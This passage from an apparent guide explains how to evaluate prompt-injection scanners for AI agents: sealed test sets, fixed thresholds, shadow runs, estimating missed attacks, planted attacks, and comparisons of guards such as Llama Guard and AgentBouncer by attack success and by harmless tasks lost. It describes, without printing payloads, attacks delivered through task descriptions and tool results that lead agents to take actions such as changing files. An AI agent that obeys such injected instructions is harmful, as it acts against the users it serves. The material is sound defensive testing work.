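Harmless texts and attacks should use the same templates. In the CASCADE data, each of the five templates contained only attacks or only harmless texts. A rule that checked only for the templates' opening words caught 72.8% of all attacks with no false alarms. The 93-pattern engine, which read the whole text, caught fewer attacks and raised some false alarms.

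A good safeguard is to keep a clean twin of every attacked text. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) tested activation probes this way. In the usual evaluation, a standard probe and the paper's own classifier, which was trained with twins, both had an AUC near 1.00. But in applications that had appeared in training, the standard probe wrongly flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins, while the paper's classifier flagged 17%.

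### A sealed test set and a fixed threshold

The team now divides its texts into a tuning set and a test set, and does not use the test set until the end. Related texts have to go in the same set, including all variants of one attack and all CVs made from one template. When Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş grouped CASCADE's 5,000 texts with their copies, they found only 1,286 independent groups. It also helps if the test traffic comes from later weeks than the tuning traffic and at least one source of attacks appears only in the test set, as in leave-one-dataset-out testing.

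Comparing many scanners on the sealed set would make the best one look better than it is. If ten scanners each had a true recall of 80% and made independent errors, the best of them would show a recall of about 84% on 200 attacks by luck. The team should choose a scanner using the tuning set and use the sealed set only to measure the one it chose.

The team also uses the tuning set to choose the threshold. If a channel can tolerate a false-positive rate of 1%, the team sets the threshold so that the scanner flags 100 of 10,000 harmless texts. It then freezes the threshold, as *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* did. On another 10,000 independent harmless texts, chance alone could give a rate between about 0.7% and 1.3%. A result well outside that range suggests that the traffic has changed or that the team split the data incorrectly. The team should also write down beforehand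 which results would make it reject the scanner.

### Running without blocking

The scanner can now run on live traffic in shadow mode, where it records its decisions but blocks nothing. Foundry supports this with a setting that only annotates text. The application's other protections have to stay on during this time.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a shadow run of a monitor in a working agent system. The monitor apparently looked for made-up content rather than injections, but the run is still relevant to testing scanners. On the first run, a rule against repeated text flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately shared. With blocking switched on, this false alarm would have recurred every day. The developers corrected the rule that day, and the monitor raised no alarms during the next 26 days. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because a monitor with no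 alarms in 26 days could still raise a false alarm on about one day in nine, and the lack of alarms doesn't show whether it missed anything.

The log should contain each text's score, the threshold and the decision. CASCADE's records left out the combined score it used to make decisions, so Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş could not recover its later blocking threshold from them.

In the example of 100,000 requests a day, the scanner flags 1,089, of which 90 are attacks. Reading all the flagged requests at a minute each would take 18 hours. A random sample of 300 of them would contain about 25 attacks, from which the team could estimate that precision is probably between 6% and 12%.

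### Attacks that nobody flagged

Recall is much harder to measure, because a missed attack raises no alarm. The obvious method is to read a random sample of the 98,911 unflagged requests. Suppose the team reads 2,000 and finds no attacks. By the rule of three, the share of attacks among unflagged requests could still be as high as 3/2,000, or 0.15%. The number missed could therefore be as high as

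$$98{,}911 \times \frac{3}{2{,}000} \approx 148$$

The scanner caught 90 attacks, so its recall could be as low as 90/238, or 38%. In this example it missed ten attacks and its recall is 90%, but the team can't tell that from the sample. Even finding one attack in the sample would leave a 95% range for recall of roughly 25% to 99%.

To show that recall is at least 80%, a team would have to read about 13,000 unflagged requests and find no attacks. At 30 seconds each, that would take about 110 hours. The team would probably find an attack, because a sample of that size has about a three in four chance of including at least one of the ten missed attacks.

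The team can measure recall more precisely by planting known attacks in the live channels, for instance by submitting CVs from invented candidates, and counting how many the scanner flags. If it flags 270 of 300, its recall on attacks like these is probably between 86% and 93%. But real attackers may do things the team didn't think of. If 60% of real attacks resemble the planted ones, and the scanner catches 90% of those but only 30% of the others, its recall on real attacks is 66%. The team should run the planted attacks in test accounts that can't do harm, and it has to leave them out when it calculates precision.

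The team can also read suspicious requests more heavily. Suppose 2,000 unflagged requests look suspicious for some other reason and contain six of the ten missed attacks. The team reads 1,000 of these and 1,000 of the other 96,911. It will probably find about three attacks in the suspicious group, and since it read half of that group, each stands for two. In general, if group $h$ has $N_h$ requests and the team finds $a_h$ attacks among the $n_h$ it reads, the estimated number missed is

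$$\hat{M} = \sum_h N_h\,\frac{a_h}{n_h}$$

Without these weights, a team that found three attacks in 2,000 requests would estimate about 150 missed attacks instead of six. The method finds examples that can help the team fix the scanner, but it leaves time to read fewer of the other requests. If the team reads 1,000 of those and finds no attacks, there could still be as many as about 291 missed attacks, almost twice the limit from the purely random sample.

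The scanner's own score is a poor guide to which traffic is suspicious, because the classifiers in Biswas's test gave many of the attacks they missed scores near zero. Alerts from a different scanner, user complaints or tool calls that nobody asked for may be better guides. Each signal reveals only the attacks that trigger it, so the team still needs the random sample.

### The application with and without the scanner

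To measure what the scanner adds, the team runs the whole application on the same tasks with and without the scanner. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) defines three useful measures: the share of tasks completed without an attack, the share completed during an attack, and the attack success rate. The team should also record delay and cost.

*AgentBouncer* (2026) reports such a test for a coding agent. The researchers paired 85 attack goals with real programming tasks and delivered each in four ways, making 340 attacks. They counted an attack as successful if it had the intended effect, such as changing a file, so they did not rely on an evaluator to interpret the agent's words. AgentBouncer itself checks the requests that tools make to the operating system. The last column gives the share of harmless tool calls in which the defence blocked anything when there were no attacks.

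| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without attacks | Harmless tool calls affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 71.5% | none |
| Llama Guard 4 on the first prompt | 84.1% | 75.3% | not applicable |
| Llama Guard 4 on every tool call | 11.5% | 1.2% | 71.6% |
| AgentSpec, written rules | 28.8% | 63.5% | 25.9% |
| AgentBouncer | 10.6% | 72.9% | 3.4% |

When Llama Guard checked every tool call, the attack success rate was nearly as low as with AgentBouncer, but the agent completed only one of 85 tasks. Meta probably trained Llama Guard for something very different from judging a programmer's commands.

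With 85 tasks, chance can move the completion rate by about ten percentage points either way, so small differences mean little. For example, the agent appears to work better when Llama Guard scans the first prompt, but the scanner is unlikely to have helped. Detecting a two-point drop would take nearly 4,000 independent tasks with the scanner and as many without it, though running the same tasks both ways reduces the number.

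A team needs to measure task completion during attacks separately. When the attack was in the task description, running Llama Guard on the first prompt cut attack success from 98% to 51%, but the agent completed only 41% of the tasks, compared with 73% without a defence. Blocking the prompt also blocks the user's legitimate request.

Classifiers made to detect prompt injection can also prevent agents from completing harmless tasks. *The Price of Safety* (2026) cites an AgentDojo result in which a detector's false alarms cut the share of harmless tasks GPT-4o completed from 69.0% to 41.5%. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculated the result on 76 tasks and got 42.1%, with a 95% interval from 32% to 53%. It also warns against relying on replays of old runs, because a replay counts a blocked task as failed, but a live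 agent may find another way to finish the task or carry out the attack.

Guards with similar attack success rates can have very different effects on ordinary work. *CT0* (2026) tests guards based on a cybersecurity model. One guard reduced successful attacks from 16 to 4 of 64, but it also reduced completed harmless tasks from 23 to 13 of 32. With another, 2 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 22 harmless tasks. A guard made of regular expressions stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 18 of the 64 attacked tasks, compared with 42 without a guard. The test used only two fixed attacks, so this result doesn't show whether the guard would stop new ones.

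The test tasks should include legitimate instructions that the agent ought to follow, because otherwise the team won't discover how often a scanner keeps the agent from completing such tasks. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a checkout page that asks the user to log in first, and includes 60 tasks that depend on such instructions. When *AutoDojo* (2026) ran this benchmark without attacks, GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of the tasks with no defence, 25.0% with PIGuard and 1.7% with ProtectAI's classifier.

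Recall on stored attacks can also be a poor predictor of how well a scanner stops live ones. Dingeto and Leeney, who work for StackOne Technologies, tested their own guard, which caught 99.2% of 133 stored attacks. In live runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, it cut attack success from 87% to 11%, while its recall might suggest a drop to about 1%. They used only scenarios in which an attack had already succeeded without the guard, so these aren't rates for attacks in general. The guard raised no false alarms on 110 realistic harmless texts, but with a sample that small, its true false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as 2.7%. The table they cite for completed tasks gives only attack success, so it's unclear how much the guard disrupts users' tasks.

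Their guard added a median of 39 milliseconds per tool result, and 72 milliseconds or more for the slowest 5%. This delay recurs at each step an agent takes. *AttriGuard* (2026) reports a larger delay, with tasks taking about three times as long under its defence. The paper's token counts cover only the main agent, not any extra models a defence uses, so a team that pays for both would need to add them together.

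### Blocking, monitoring and retesting

If the results are acceptable, the team can start blocking, preferably one channel at a time. Turning on blocking for a random half of users lets the team check whether they finish fewer legitimate tasks than the other half. Blocked users need a way to appeal, but appeals undercount false alarms because many people give up instead.

After that, the team tracks the share of texts flagged in each channel and reads a random sample of both flagged and unflagged texts every week. A sudden rise in flagged texts may come from an attack or from a harmless change, such as a new CV template. Planting attacks can reveal a fault that stops the scanner from flagging anything, which would otherwise look like a week without attacks.

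A new scanner version or threshold requires a full retest. A new model behind the same scanner does too, because it may follow more of the attacks that the scanner misses, and an activation probe would need retraining. A new data source can change the false-positive rate just because its format is different. The team can detect unannounced updates to a hosted scanner by sending it the same small set of texts every day and comparing the scores. Once the team changes the scanner based on results from the sealed set, that set becomes tuning data, and the next test needs a new one.

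### What a test report should state

A good test report includes enough detail for someone else to repeat the test and recalculate the rates. Several items here come from a checklist that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş wrote after auditing CASCADE.

- The scanner's version, settings and test date, with the full prompt if a language model acts as judge.
- The exact input the scanner received, including any system prompt, source labels and splitting of long texts.
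- The number of texts that the scanner allowed, blocked, referred to a person or failed to process, and which of these outcomes count as catching an attack.
- The threshold, the data used to choose it, and whether earlier requests can affect a decision.
- The sources of the attacks and harmless texts, the number of independent groups after removing copies, and any known overlap with the scanner's training data.
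- The labelling rules, the agreement between labellers, and the results with disputed cases counted each way.
- Recall and the false-positive rate for each channel and attack type, with counts and margins of error, and with untested combinations left visible.
- The unit of each false-positive rate, such as a piece of text, a document, a request or a whole task.
- The score of a simple rule that looks only at templates or other traces of how the testers built the data.
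- The estimated share of attacks in live traffic, the precision measured there, the number of unflagged texts read, and the lowest recall compatible with what the readers found.
- Attack success, completed tasks with and without attacks, delay and total cost, each measured with the scanner on and off.
- Who ran and paid for the test, whether they sell the scanner, and where others can find the record of each decision.
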